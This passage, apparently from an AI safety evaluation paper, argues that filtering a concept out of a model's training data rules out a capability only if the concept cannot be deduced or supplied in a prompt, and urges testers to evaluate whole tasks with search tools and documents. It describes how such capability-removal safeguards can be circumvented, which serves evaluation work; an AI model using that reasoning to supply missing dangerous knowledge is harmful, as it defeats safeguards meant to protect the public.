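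The absence of one concept can rule out a capability only if the capability needs that concept and nothing can replace it. Suppose a procedure requires ten pieces of knowledge and a model lacks one of them completely. The model should fail every time unless it can deduce the missing piece or a user pastes it into the prompt, in which case it may succeed as often as a model that had all ten. Although all-or-nothing representation would make the missing piece easier to identify, the model or a user could still supply it just as easily.

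Testers who want to rule out a capability therefore need to test the model on the whole task with search tools and relevant documents, as well as question it without them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model may add little if a person could use the same search tool directly. The greater concern is a task that requires information that is easy to find but hard to put together, because a model that can combine it could be dangerous without having stored any of the facts that a filter removes.
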